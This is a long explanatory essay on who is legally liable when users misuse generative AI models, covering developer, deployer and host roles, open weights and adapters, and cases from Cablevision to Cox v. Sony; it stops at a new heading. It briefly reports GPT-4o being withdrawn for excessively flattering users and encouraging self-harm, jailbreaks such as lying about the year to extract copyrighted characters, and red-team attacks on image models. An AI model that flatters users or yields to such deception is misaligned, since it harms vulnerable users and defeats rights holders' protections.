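# Who Is Responsible for Misuse of an AI Model: Developers, Deployers and Hosts

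## The three businesses behind a misused model

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Most people use them lawfully, but some use them to copy protected works, make sexual images of real people, defame or defraud. The user did not build the model and often does not run it. Up to three businesses may be involved: one that trained the model, one that put it into an app, and one that hosts the model or the files that extend it. If a business is liable, or legally responsible, for the user's act, it usually has to pay the victim or obey a court order to stop. Many of the liability rules come from older disputes over music venues, video recorders and file-sharing software, and courts and legislatures are still working out how they apply to AI.

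### Who does what

A developer trains and releases a foundation model, a large model that others can build products on. Training sets the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine its output. A deployer puts the model into a product for users. Some deployers add a lot of their own, while others sell little more than an app wrapper, which mostly passes requests to someone else's model. A host stores or distributes what others upload, whether models, apps or finished pictures. The user is the person whose request produces the harmful output.

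Suppose developer A has trained an image model, and deployer B runs a photo-editing app on top of it. Platform C hosts adapters, small files of extra parameters that make a base model reliably draw a given person, character or style. User D, a university student, makes either pictures of a copyrighted cartoon character or a sexual image of a classmate who never agreed to it. D and the classmate are both adults, so the separate and stricter law on child sexual abuse material does not apply.

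Real supply chains have more links than this. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) also lists suppliers of data and computing power, and Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, count eight stages from creative work to finished output. Those suppliers are further removed from D's request than A, B and C are.

No one in the chain sees all of it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know the limits of their models but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less skilled, and users know their own purposes best. Reed and colleagues are writing about regulated firms, such as banks, whose AI does something nobody wanted. In a case of misuse, by contrast, D knows exactly what the picture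 is for, and the businesses have to guess. How well they can guess depends mainly on whose computers run the model.

### A closed model on the developer's servers

With a closed model, A keeps the weights. D uploads a photograph to B's app and types a request. The app sends both to A's servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The model produces the picture there, and the app displays it. A can therefore inspect the request, the photograph and the result. A usually doesn't know D's name, because the request arrives under B's account. B holds D's login and payment details.

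Both companies can intervene. B can check a request before forwarding it, and can close D's account. A can refuse the request, block the output or cut off B altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what developers that host their own models can do: monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update safeguards and discontinue the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of withdrawal. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

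This control has limits. Users can get past the safeguards of closed models with jailbreaks, prompts worded to evade them. Better filters would not catch all misuse either, because the fact that makes a request wrongful may not appear in its content. A picture of a cartoon character looks the same whether or not the studio has licensed it, and a photograph does not show whether its subject has consented.

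The developer does not always own the servers, either. Microsoft's *FLUX.2-pro* page offers an image model that Black Forest Labs developed and that Microsoft sells and manages through its Azure cloud. Day-to-day monitoring then falls to the cloud company, and what the developer knows about the model's use depends on what that company passes back.

### An open-weight model on someone else's computers

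With an open-weight model, A publishes the weights and B downloads them. B's own servers produce the pictures, so only B sees the requests. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developers of such models cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a given misuse to its source. They also cannot recall the model. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model downloaded over three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would still work.

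D may also skip B and run the model on a home computer, where no business can see or stop the request. A can ship a filter with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has the model can trivially switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will lack the skill or motive to do so, but the users who matter here have both.

Most of what A can still do comes before release. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the company's own approach. It filters pornography out of its training data, then trains the model further to suppress sexual images of real people. It releases its most capable open models under licences that forbid unlawful use and require deployers to run filters. An outside firm, Cinder, attacked the FLUX.2 models with prompts designed to produce sexual images of real people or of children, and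 the further training cut successful attacks by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions. The main weakness of open release is that users can retrain the model, and the tests did not directly measure what happens when they do. After release, the company monitors the developer community and sends takedown requests to services that misuse its models, but it cannot shut those services down.

The loss of oversight is also part of the appeal of open weights. People can run the model privately on their own machines, and independent researchers can examine and adapt it without asking permission. A rule that made A answerable for every copy would tend to limit these uses too.

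### An adapter on a sharing platform

The third arrangement starts from an open-weight model and adds a new participant, a user who collects photographs of one person and trains an adapter on them, usually by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Training leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts only small sets of numbers added to the model's layers, so it takes little computing power. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites guides and model descriptions that say 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory are enough. The user then uploads the adapter to C, where D finds it, downloads it and loads it into a copy of A's model.

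An adapter can undo A's work. If A kept sexual images out of the training data, an adapter's maker can put them back, and Hawkins and colleagues quote one who advertised doing so. A finds out only by looking on platforms such as C.

C sees different information than A or B would. It has the file, its title, tags and sample pictures, the uploader's account and the number of downloads, but not the pictures people make with the file at home. For the cartoon character, the title may be enough, since it will probably name the character. For real people, the labels reveal less. On Civitai, a large sharing platform, Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous. About 14 percent of the models were also tagged "sexy", but only 0.2 percent were tagged "nude". Civitai prohibited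 sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to disclose the purpose.

C can refuse an upload, delete a file, ban an account or demand proof of consent. Bans could help considerably, because a single account had uploaded 975 of those models. C cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

One company may also hold all three roles. A firm can train an image model, offer it in its own app and run the social network where users post the results. Its systems then hold D's account, the request, the picture and the published copy, so the gaps between A, B and C disappear.

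### The EU's different vocabulary

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses some of these words in other senses. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. So A is the provider of a model and B is the provider of a system. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A newspaper that illustrates its articles with B's app is therefore a deployer, but D is not, because he or she makes a picture of a classmate for private reasons.

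| Role | In the example | Closest term in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Deployer | B | Provider of an AI system |
| Host | C | Distributor, if it commercially supplies AI systems made by others |
| User | D | None for private use; deployer for professional use |

The host fits the Act's categories worst. A "distributor" under the Act supplies AI systems, and an adapter on its own is hardly a system. Storing a model does not make C its provider either. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider, though a business that modifies a model heavily enough can become a provider.

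The difference in vocabulary affects research as well as law. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) sorted 9,001 AI incidents by the Act's definitions, so they didn't count private users as deployers. One of their source databases had listed hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose system the hackers had exploited. Reed and colleagues find the Act's terms unhelpful because the business between developer and user needs its own name. They call that business the deployer. From here on, "deployer" has their meaning, except in discussion of the Act itself.

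### Direct and secondary liability

Direct liability is liability for one's own wrong, and secondary liability is liability for someone else's. If a courier runs a red light and injures a cyclist, the courier is directly liable. The courier's employer may be secondarily liable and have to pay the cyclist too.

Contributory liability, one of the two main forms of secondary liability, falls on a person who helps or causes another's wrong with the required state of mind. Someone who lends a neighbour a ladder risks contributory liability if they know the neighbour means to break into a house with it, but not if they lend it for cleaning gutters. The required state of mind is much disputed, and the US Supreme Court gave a narrow answer for copyright in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026.

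Vicarious liability depends on control over the wrongdoer. The standard case is employment. A torts textbook on Open Casebook gives the example of McDonald's being liable for an employee's carelessness at work. In copyright law, the defendant must also profit directly from the wrong. *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives the example of a venue owner held liable by courts for infringing music that others performed there.

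Fault means conduct that the law treats as blameworthy, whether deliberate or careless. A shopkeeper who leaves a spill on the floor all afternoon is at fault when a customer slips. Vicarious liability does not require fault by the employer, so one who chose and trained the courier well may still have to pay. An employer who carelessly hires a dangerous driver is at fault for the hiring, and is directly liable for it. A victim of AI misuse can likewise argue that A or B must answer for D's wrong, or that A or B did wrong itself by leaving out a precaution.

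Secondary liability requires a wrong by someone else. If D's drawing of the cartoon character is a lawful parody, A, B and C cannot be secondarily liable for it.

### Why victims look past the user

Suing D is often pointless, because D may be anonymous or have no money. For the cartoon studio, D is also one of thousands, so a judgment against D changes little. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *MGM v. Grokster*, its 2005 decision on file-sharing software. It observed that when very many people infringe with the same product, suing its distributor may be the only practical way to enforce the copyright (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). Zimmerman (2005), in *Daddy Are We There Yet*, adds that copyright industries dislike suing their own customers and prefer a visible intermediary who attracts less sympathy. The classmate, by contrast, may well know who D is, but a judgment against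 D does not take the adapter off C's platform or stop the next user.

Copyright owners have brought many of the leading cases, partly because they can win large damages. US law lets them claim between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A service that is liable for 10,000 songs could therefore owe between $7.5 million and $1.5 billion. The Copyright Act also sets no express standard for secondary liability, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so judges had to develop one case by case. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from most claims over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims, so victims of other online wrongs had less chance to build up a similar body of cases.

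Copyright doctrine therefore applies to the classmate's case only by analogy. Her claim depends on privacy law, the general law of civil wrongs or statutes about intimate images, each with its own conditions. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025) identifies two obstacles to such claims in US law: many statutes and civil wrongs require proof of the defendant's state of mind, and constitutional protection of speech may cover a model's output. The analogy still has some basis, because judges took the copyright rules largely from the common law of civil wrongs, which dealt with questions of knowledge, encouragement and control long before the VCR existed.

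## Whose act is the output?

Secondary liability requires a wrong by someone else, so a court must first decide who committed the wrong. When student D requests a picture and a company's model produces a protected cartoon character, either D or the company that runs the model might be considered the one who made the copy. The company can only be secondarily liable if D made the copy, but it is directly liable if it made the copy itself. In copyright, what the company knew hardly matters when its liability is direct.

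### The user acts and the model is a tool

Direct copyright infringement is a strict-liability wrong, so people can commit it without knowing that a work is protected, or even that they are copying. But they must have done the copying, a requirement that US courts call volitional conduct. Lee and colleagues explain that this requirement exists to separate direct infringers from indirect ones, not to excuse anyone. It identifies the person whose actions toward a particular work most closely caused the copy. For example, customers who operate a copy shop's photocopiers make the copies themselves, but the shop makes them if its staff do the copying.

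The leading case on automated copying is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision*. Cablevision, a cable company, let customers record programmes on its servers and play them back at home. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. The court distinguished asking an employee, who then chooses to operate the machine, from giving a command to a machine that responds automatically. Cablevision chose which channels customers could record, but the court thought that choice too remote from the making of each copy.

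Perplexity now makes the same argument about AI. Its "answer engine" searches the web and has a language model write a reply from the pages it finds. CNN (2026) sued the company in May over answers that allegedly reproduce its journalism. Perplexity's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Complaint* (2026), filed in August, argues that no answer appears until a user enters a prompt, and that no employee takes part after that. In CNN's own examples, someone had asked for CNN's material, sometimes by article title. Perplexity adds that choosing the sources would not matter, since Cablevision chose the channels. The motion does not address CNN's separate claim about copies stored in Perplexity's databases. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

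This defence is unusual. Most AI companies have relied on fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses, as Spencer West's *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield* points out. Perplexity raised the "no volition" defence against Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025), and then against two newspapers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026).

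The comparison with *Cablevision* is weaker than the brief suggests. A Cablevision customer chose a programme and received it unchanged. Perplexity's system finds the pages, selects from them and composes the text, so a user who asks what happened in an election could receive CNN's sentences without having chosen them. The Second Circuit also left open whether a company might contribute so much to a copy that it is directly liable even though someone else gave the command to make it. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a service streaming broadcast television had itself performed the programmes, although every stream began with a subscriber's click. The decision may not reach far, because the majority relied heavily on Aereo's resemblance to the cable systems that Congress had meant to regulate, but it does show that an automatic response to a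 user is not always the user's act alone.

### The company acts because the expression comes from the model

Copyright protects expression, such as specific words or drawings, but not ideas. The opposing argument is based on where the expression in an output comes from. A video recorder is empty when it is made, and everything on its tapes comes from elsewhere, whereas a model's weights already encode information about its training works. Someone who types "Elsa" to get the heroine of Disney's *Frozen* supplies only a name, and the model supplies the face, braid and dress. Lee and colleagues conclude that when an output resembles a protected work, most of the information in it came from the model rather than the prompt.

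They draw two consequences. First, the company that runs the model may resemble a bookshop that stocks both legitimate and pirated editions. The customer asks for something to read, but the shop chose its stock and hands over the pirated copy. Second, if a court regards a model's weights as containing copies of protected works, a developer that releases them directly infringes copyright, whatever users later do. The developer could not then rely on the rule that protected makers of video recorders, because that rule limits only secondary liability.

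The company can be liable for copying even if nobody there meant to copy anything. A court held George Harrison liable for subconsciously copying the melody of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". Lee and colleagues think this doctrine suits AI surprisingly well where one party supplies both the model and the prompt. The model took in protected material and produced something similar, and no one can fully inspect what happened in between.

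Still, the origin of the expression cannot settle the matter alone. Cablevision's customers supplied no expression either. They only chose which film to copy from the cable company's feed, yet the court held that they had made the copies. A sensible test therefore has to consider how far the user selected the work as well as who supplied its content, and some prompts select a work much more specifically than others.

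### Three kinds of request

Suppose D types "princess" and the app returns a recognisable Elsa. On a strict reading of the tool argument, D is the direct infringer because D pressed the button, and D's innocence is no defence because liability is strict. That is an odd result, since the company, not D, chose the training data. Lee and colleagues see a reasonable argument that in such cases the service infringes and the user does not. If D types "Elsa" instead, the case against D is stronger, because D has picked the character and the service looks more like a self-service photocopier. Whether the prompt identifies the work matters more than how long the prompt is. There may also be no infringement at all, because copyright does not protect stock features of wintry princesses such as blond hair and ice crystals.

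A detailed prompt can identify a work without naming it. Lee and colleagues reproduce a picture that a user made with OpenAI's DALL·E 3 by describing wooden platforms, shimmering coins and a character with a red hat and blue overalls, "similar to a well-known plumber". The user plainly wanted Nintendo's Mario, but the description consists mostly of ideas, and the model produced the drawing. The arguments for attributing the output to the user and to the company are both strong here, and a court could accept both. Lee and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a *Frozen 3* screenplay from a service trained on thousands of film scripts and then tuned to write sequels. Each could be a direct infringer, because the user sought an infringing work and the company built a system for producing such works.

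Users can also deceive the system. One got ChatGPT to draw the comic-strip characters Calvin and Hobbes by lying about the current year, so that the copyright seemed to have expired. The lie is good evidence that the user chose to copy, but the characters' appearance still came from the model.

The positions are reversed if D uploads a drawing of the cartoon character and asks for it on a birthday card. D has then supplied both the choice and the expression, and deployer B's app is close to a photocopier. Lee and colleagues note that a service with detailed logs could show whether the user was the source. The more the user adds, the harder it is to call the output the company's own copy. A Chinese court, for example, treated a platform as a helper when users had trained and uploaded the adapter.

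The photograph of the classmate fits neither argument well, because D supplies her face, the model supplies a naked body, and the sexual image of her requires both. Copyright in the photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, so asking who copied it does not address the harm to her. Her claim depends on whether the relevant law forbids creating such an image, publishing it or both, and on whether "creating" covers a company whose system produces the image on request.

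According to Lee and colleagues, whether the direct infringer is the user, the provider or both is partly a question of fact and partly one of policy. They reject the possibility that there is no direct infringer, because then nobody could be secondarily liable either, and making the output would fall outside copyright entirely.

### Finding an infringing user: the publishers' first suit against Anthropic

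A claimant who treats the user as the infringer has to show that an infringing user exists. In October 2023 Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over about 500 songs. They alleged that Anthropic had trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude reproduced them when prompted. They claimed direct infringement by Anthropic, as well as contributory and vicarious liability for infringement by Claude's users.

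The court dismissed the two secondary claims in March 2025 but allowed the publishers to try again. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), alleging that unidentified users might ask for lyrics was not enough. At least some of the publishers' examples came from the publishers themselves or their investigators. The judge did not decide whether an investigator's prompt could count as infringement by a third party, because the complaint referred only to "users" in general. It might not, since an owner who copies its own lyrics, or pays someone to do so, has arguably consented to the copying. The vicarious claim also failed for lack of an infringing third party, even though the court accepted that Anthropic profited by charging for prompts and outputs.

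After the publishers amended their complaint, Judge Eumi Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the claims proceed in her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). The new complaint alleged that "countless" users had asked for the lyrics. It also alleged that Anthropic had collected prompts and outputs containing lyrics while developing guardrails meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics. This time Anthropic disputed only its knowledge and its financial interest. The judge had to take the allegations as true at that stage, so her order does not establish that any user infringed.

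In April 2026 the publishers gave up both secondary claims anyway, in Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026). "With prejudice" means they cannot bring the claims again. Anthropic had declined to agree to the dismissal, and the publishers said they would seek the court's permission if necessary. They gave no reason in the notice, but they filed it a month after the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* made contributory liability much harder to prove. *Cox* did not change the test for vicarious liability, so it cannot fully explain why they dropped both claims.

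The publishers kept their claim that Anthropic itself infringed and their claim about the removal of copyright information. Both sides asked for judgment without a trial, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, listed a hearing for 21 October 2026. Investigators' prompts are more useful on the direct infringement claim because they show what Anthropic's own system produced. Anthropic could still object that the publishers asked for the copies.

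Proof is still a problem. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the complaint in the publishers' second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, contains no example of an infringing output. Perplexity makes a similar objection against CNN, which listed nearly 20,000 works but described outputs for seven. Perplexity suggests that CNN's lawyers engineered those outputs with prompts that ordinary users would not write.

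Claimants do not have to choose one theory of liability at the start. A court let news publishers proceed with both direct and secondary claims against the developer Cohere. The direct claims covered AI-written summaries that allegedly substitute for the publishers' articles, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025).

### Munich and London

European courts do not apply the American test of volitional conduct, but defendants there have also tried to place responsibility on the user. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, showed in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that OpenAI's models would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that the user who wrote the prompt should answer for the output, but the Munich Regional Court rejected this argument in its decision of 11 November 2025.

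The court held OpenAI responsible because the company had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and operated the models, while simple prompts did little to determine the content of the replies. The court also held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the memorised lyrics were copies within the weights. This is very close to Lee and colleagues' argument. Because the ruling rests on simple prompts, it leaves room for a different answer where a user pastes in the text or works hard to extract it. It was a first-instance judgment and open to appeal.

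A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, complained that Stability had used its photographs to train the image model Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial Getty had dropped its copyright claims over training and outputs, so the judge, Joanna Smith, never decided who copies a photograph when Stable Diffusion produces one. She did decide a similar question in trade mark law, because some outputs carried versions of Getty's and iStock's watermarks. Stability argued that users were responsible for these. The judge rejected that argument where people used the model through Stability's own services, because Stability, not the user, controlled what the model had learned. She found only a few infringements, all involving older versions of the model, and she did not hold Stability responsible for early versions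 that other groups had released on their own pages.

That distinction follows the technical one between running a model and no longer being able to see how it is used, and it would spare a developer from answering for every copy in circulation. It is also easy to blame the company for a watermark, because hardly any user wants one. The judgment gives less guidance on a user who asks for a protected character by name.

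Courts in London and Munich reached opposite results on the weights. In London, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into Britain. The judge rejected this because the model did not store Getty's photographs. Getty obtained permission to appeal on this point in December 2025. The results differed partly because GEMA, in the Munich case, could show particular lyrics coming out of the models. In Getty's separate California suit, a judge let most of its claims proceed in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Judge Thompson Denies Most of Stability AI Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

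The disagreement matters most for open-weight models. When D makes a picture by running such a model on a home computer, developer A does nothing at that moment, so a court could hardly call the picture A's act. It could hold A directly liable for distributing the weights only if it agreed with the Munich court that the weights contain a copy.

### Section 230 and generated content

The classmate's claim raises the same issue under Section 230, which protects a service only against claims over information that someone else provided. If the company's own model made the picture, immunity depends on whether the picture counts as someone else's content. Under the statute, a provider of information is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so a company that contributed to the picture cannot gain immunity by showing that D contributed too.

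Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley analysed this problem in a law journal article, which Henderson summarises in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023). They expect the answer to depend on technical design. A system that pieces together extracts from other people's pages, as Google does in its search snippets, has a plausible claim to immunity, but the claim weakens as the system composes more of the text itself. In a non-binding remark during *Gonzalez v. Google*, a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the immunity would probably not cover generative AI.

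The case for immunity is that the user supplies the idea and the company supplies a neutral tool. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held a housing site partly responsible for discriminatory preferences that it had required users to select from menus, but not for what they wrote in an open text box. An app with an "undress" button resembles the menus. An ordinary chatbot looks more like the text box, but the comparison seems to fail for most generated content, because the text box displayed users' own words, while a chatbot returns sentences or images that its users never made.

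Henderson also points out that the law might reward companies that do less about safety, because the more a developer shapes a model's output to its own preferences, the more the output looks like the developer's content. This risk is probably smaller for simple refusals, since a model that declines to draw the classmate has created nothing to sue over. Section 230 also separately protects services that restrict objectionable material in good faith. The risk is more serious when training changes the content of the model's answers.

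In a separate article, Henderson, Eugene Volokh and Lemley argue that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, probably protects AI output, partly because developers may be speaking through their models. A developer that claims the output as its own speech can hardly also argue that the speech belongs to someone else. It could avoid the contradiction by relying instead on their other argument, that users have a right to receive information.

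A company that loses the immunity is liable only if the classmate proves every element of her claim, and Stanford HAI lists several obstacles. For example, the company may not have known of the particular use, and a user who defeated its safeguards with elaborate prompts or by retraining the model may have broken the chain of causation.

### What changes if the output is the company's own act

The cartoon studio's case becomes easier in almost every respect. The studio does not have to identify D, prove that D infringed, or show that the company knew about D's request. The model's many lawful uses do not help the company. The company can still argue that the picture copies only unprotected features or that it is fair use. The company's state of mind mainly affects the amount of damages.

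Such a rule gives the company a strong reason to filter both training data and outputs. It is also harsh, because a careful developer is as liable for an unexpected resemblance as a careless one, and no company can check every picture against every protected work. The tool argument is too lenient. If only the user copies, the company can be liable only under the rules on secondary liability, and since *Cox* a company that merely knows about infringement and keeps providing the service is no longer a contributory infringer. US courts could once decide that the user was the copier and still hold a company liable for ignoring specific infringements. They now have less room to do so, which makes it far more important to decide who copied.

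The classmate gains less, because laws on intimate images commonly require knowledge or intent even from the person who makes or publishes the picture. Even if a court decided that the picture was the company's own act, it might still have to ask what the company knew about her, her age and her lack of consent.

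## Knowing about misuse

If a court decides that student D, rather than the company, made the infringing picture, the cartoon studio has to show why the company should be liable for what D did. For about half a century, US courts began such cases by asking what the company knew. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that knowledge is not enough for contributory copyright liability, but knowledge still matters in other areas of law, including several that the classmate might use.

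### Kinds of knowledge

General knowledge is awareness that some users commit wrongs. Deployer B has it if its staff read in the news that students use photo apps like B's to make fake nude pictures of classmates. Specific knowledge is awareness of a particular wrong. B has it once someone at B reads the classmate's email containing D's username and a copy of the picture.

Through that reader, B also has actual knowledge, which is real awareness. Constructive knowledge is what the law attributes to someone who should have known. If the email sits unopened for a month because B employs nobody to handle complaints, a court may treat B as knowing what it contains. This distinction is independent of the one between specific and general knowledge. B has constructive knowledge of a specific wrong from the unopened email, and actual knowledge of a general problem from the news story.

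Courts generally treat wilful blindness as equivalent to actual knowledge. In a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court defined it as believing there is a high probability that a fact exists and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. B would be wilfully blind if a manager heard that many uploads looked like school photographs and had the logs deleted before anyone could check. Missing reports because an inbox is understaffed does not qualify, because it is careless rather than deliberate.

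Intent concerns what a person is trying to achieve. B may know that some users will misuse its app and sincerely regret it. But if B's support worker teaches D to word a request so that the filter misses it, the worker is trying to help D succeed. The law sometimes infers intent when a person goes ahead knowing that a wrong is practically certain to follow. A central disagreement in *Cox v. Sony* was how far copyright law should make this inference.

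### The older copyright test

The older test comes from *Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists Management* (1971), a Second Circuit case about unlicensed music at concerts. Under that test, anyone who knew of infringing activity and induced, caused or materially contributed to it was liable. Material contribution was fairly easy to show, because it included supplying equipment that made infringement easier. Many disputes therefore depended on whether the defendant knew of the infringement, and the appeals courts disagreed about how much a claimant had to prove.

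The Second Circuit required only that the defendant had reason to know of the infringement. The claimant did not have to show that the defendant knew of particular copies, but a vague awareness that infringement was possible was not enough. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, required actual knowledge of specific infringements or wilful blindness to them. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit's test for online services, under which an operator that actually knew specific infringing material was available on its system had to take simple measures against it.

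The difference mattered in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, where Judge Sidney Stein of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York applied the Second Circuit's test to claims by the Times and other news publishers. The publishers argued that if ChatGPT's users were the ones copying articles, OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to the copying. The companies wanted the judge to require knowledge of specific acts, but he refused and let the claims proceed in April 2025. The publishers had alleged widely publicised reports of users extracting copyrighted text, disagreements about copyright inside OpenAI, and a warning from the Times itself. They had also attached many examples of outputs, including over 100 pages from the Times. Taken as true, these allegations gave the companies at least a reason to investigate.

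The companies also relied on *Sony v. Universal* (1984), which protected the maker of a video recorder with substantial lawful uses. Judge Stein distinguished that case because Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale, whereas OpenAI's models answer every prompt, and because Sony had not built its recorder out of other people's programmes.

In December 2025 Judge Stein let a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis proceed under a standard of actual or constructive knowledge. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI’s alleged circumvention* (2025) warned that this standard might not survive the Supreme Court's coming decision in *Cox*.

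### *Cox v. Sony*

Cox, the defendant in the US Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), sold internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies had hired MarkMonitor, a firm whose software detects illegal file sharing and traces it to an internet connection. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to infringe copyright.

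Cox warned subscribers after the second notice, suspended them after further notices, and considered termination after 13. It terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement during the period, but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also cited messages in which Cox employees complained about the notices and wanted to protect subscription revenue. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement reported to it.

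A jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement, found its conduct wilful, and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, almost $100,000 each. The Fourth Circuit upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept supplying customers it knew were infringing. It rejected vicarious liability because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement, and it ordered a new assessment of damages. The Supreme Court took up only the contributory claim.

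On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in just two ways:

- **Inducement:** the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts. The distributors in *Grokster*, for example, had promoted their file-sharing software as a tool for infringement.
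- **A service tailored to infringement:** the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox's conduct fitted neither basis for liability, because internet access has many lawful uses and Cox had discouraged infringement, if only half-heartedly. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it was not a separate basis for liability.

Thomas reasoned that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and that Congress normally says so when it wants such liability. The Court was therefore unwilling to go beyond the forms of liability its precedents had recognised. In those precedents, it had repeatedly treated knowledge as insufficient, beginning with *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), a case about an unlicensed film of *Ben-Hur*. Thomas also pointed to patent law, on which the Court has drawn in copyright cases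 before, and which has two comparable routes to liability.

### Justice Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the limit of two routes. Her argument has six steps:

1. In *Sony v. Universal* the Court held that the Copyright Act implies secondary liability, and it looked to other areas of law to decide how far that liability extends.
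2. In *Grokster* the Court added that *Sony v. Universal* had not displaced other fault-based rules from the common law.
3. Precedents that interpret a statute carry special weight, particularly when Congress has legislated in reliance on them. The Court settled long ago that the Act implies secondary liability, so it no longer matters that Congress usually creates such liability expressly.
4. Congress did legislate in reliance on them. In 1998 it gave internet providers a safe harbour if they terminate repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. That is an incentive only if providers would otherwise risk liability.
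5. The majority has removed the risk. Cox's own lawyer conceded that the safe harbour would no longer do anything. A provider could even sell a connection to a customer who announces that another company cut him off for years of piracy.
6. The Court should therefore have asked whether some other common-law rule, such as aiding and abetting, made Cox liable.

The second step is the hardest for the majority to answer, because Thomas does not discuss the passage in *Grokster* that kept other common-law rules available. He does answer the fourth and fifth. The 1998 law creates defences rather than liability, and under it, failing to qualify for the safe harbour does not count against a provider's other defences. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, add that Congress wrote the law to protect services while courts worked out the confused rules of online copyright. This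 explains how the safe harbour can coexist with *Cox*, though access providers now have little reason to use it.

Cotropia and Gibson accept the example of the self-declared pirate, but reply that a power company or a shop selling network cables would not be liable for supplying him either. The comparison works well for suppliers who know nothing about their customers' plans, but is less convincing for one who has just heard the customer announce his plan. Sotomayor gives the example of someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. The common law can treat that supplier as intending to help even if he did not want anyone shot. Cotropia and Gibson support the decision overall, but they also say that the majority mangles the ordinary meaning of intent.

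### Aiding and abetting outside copyright

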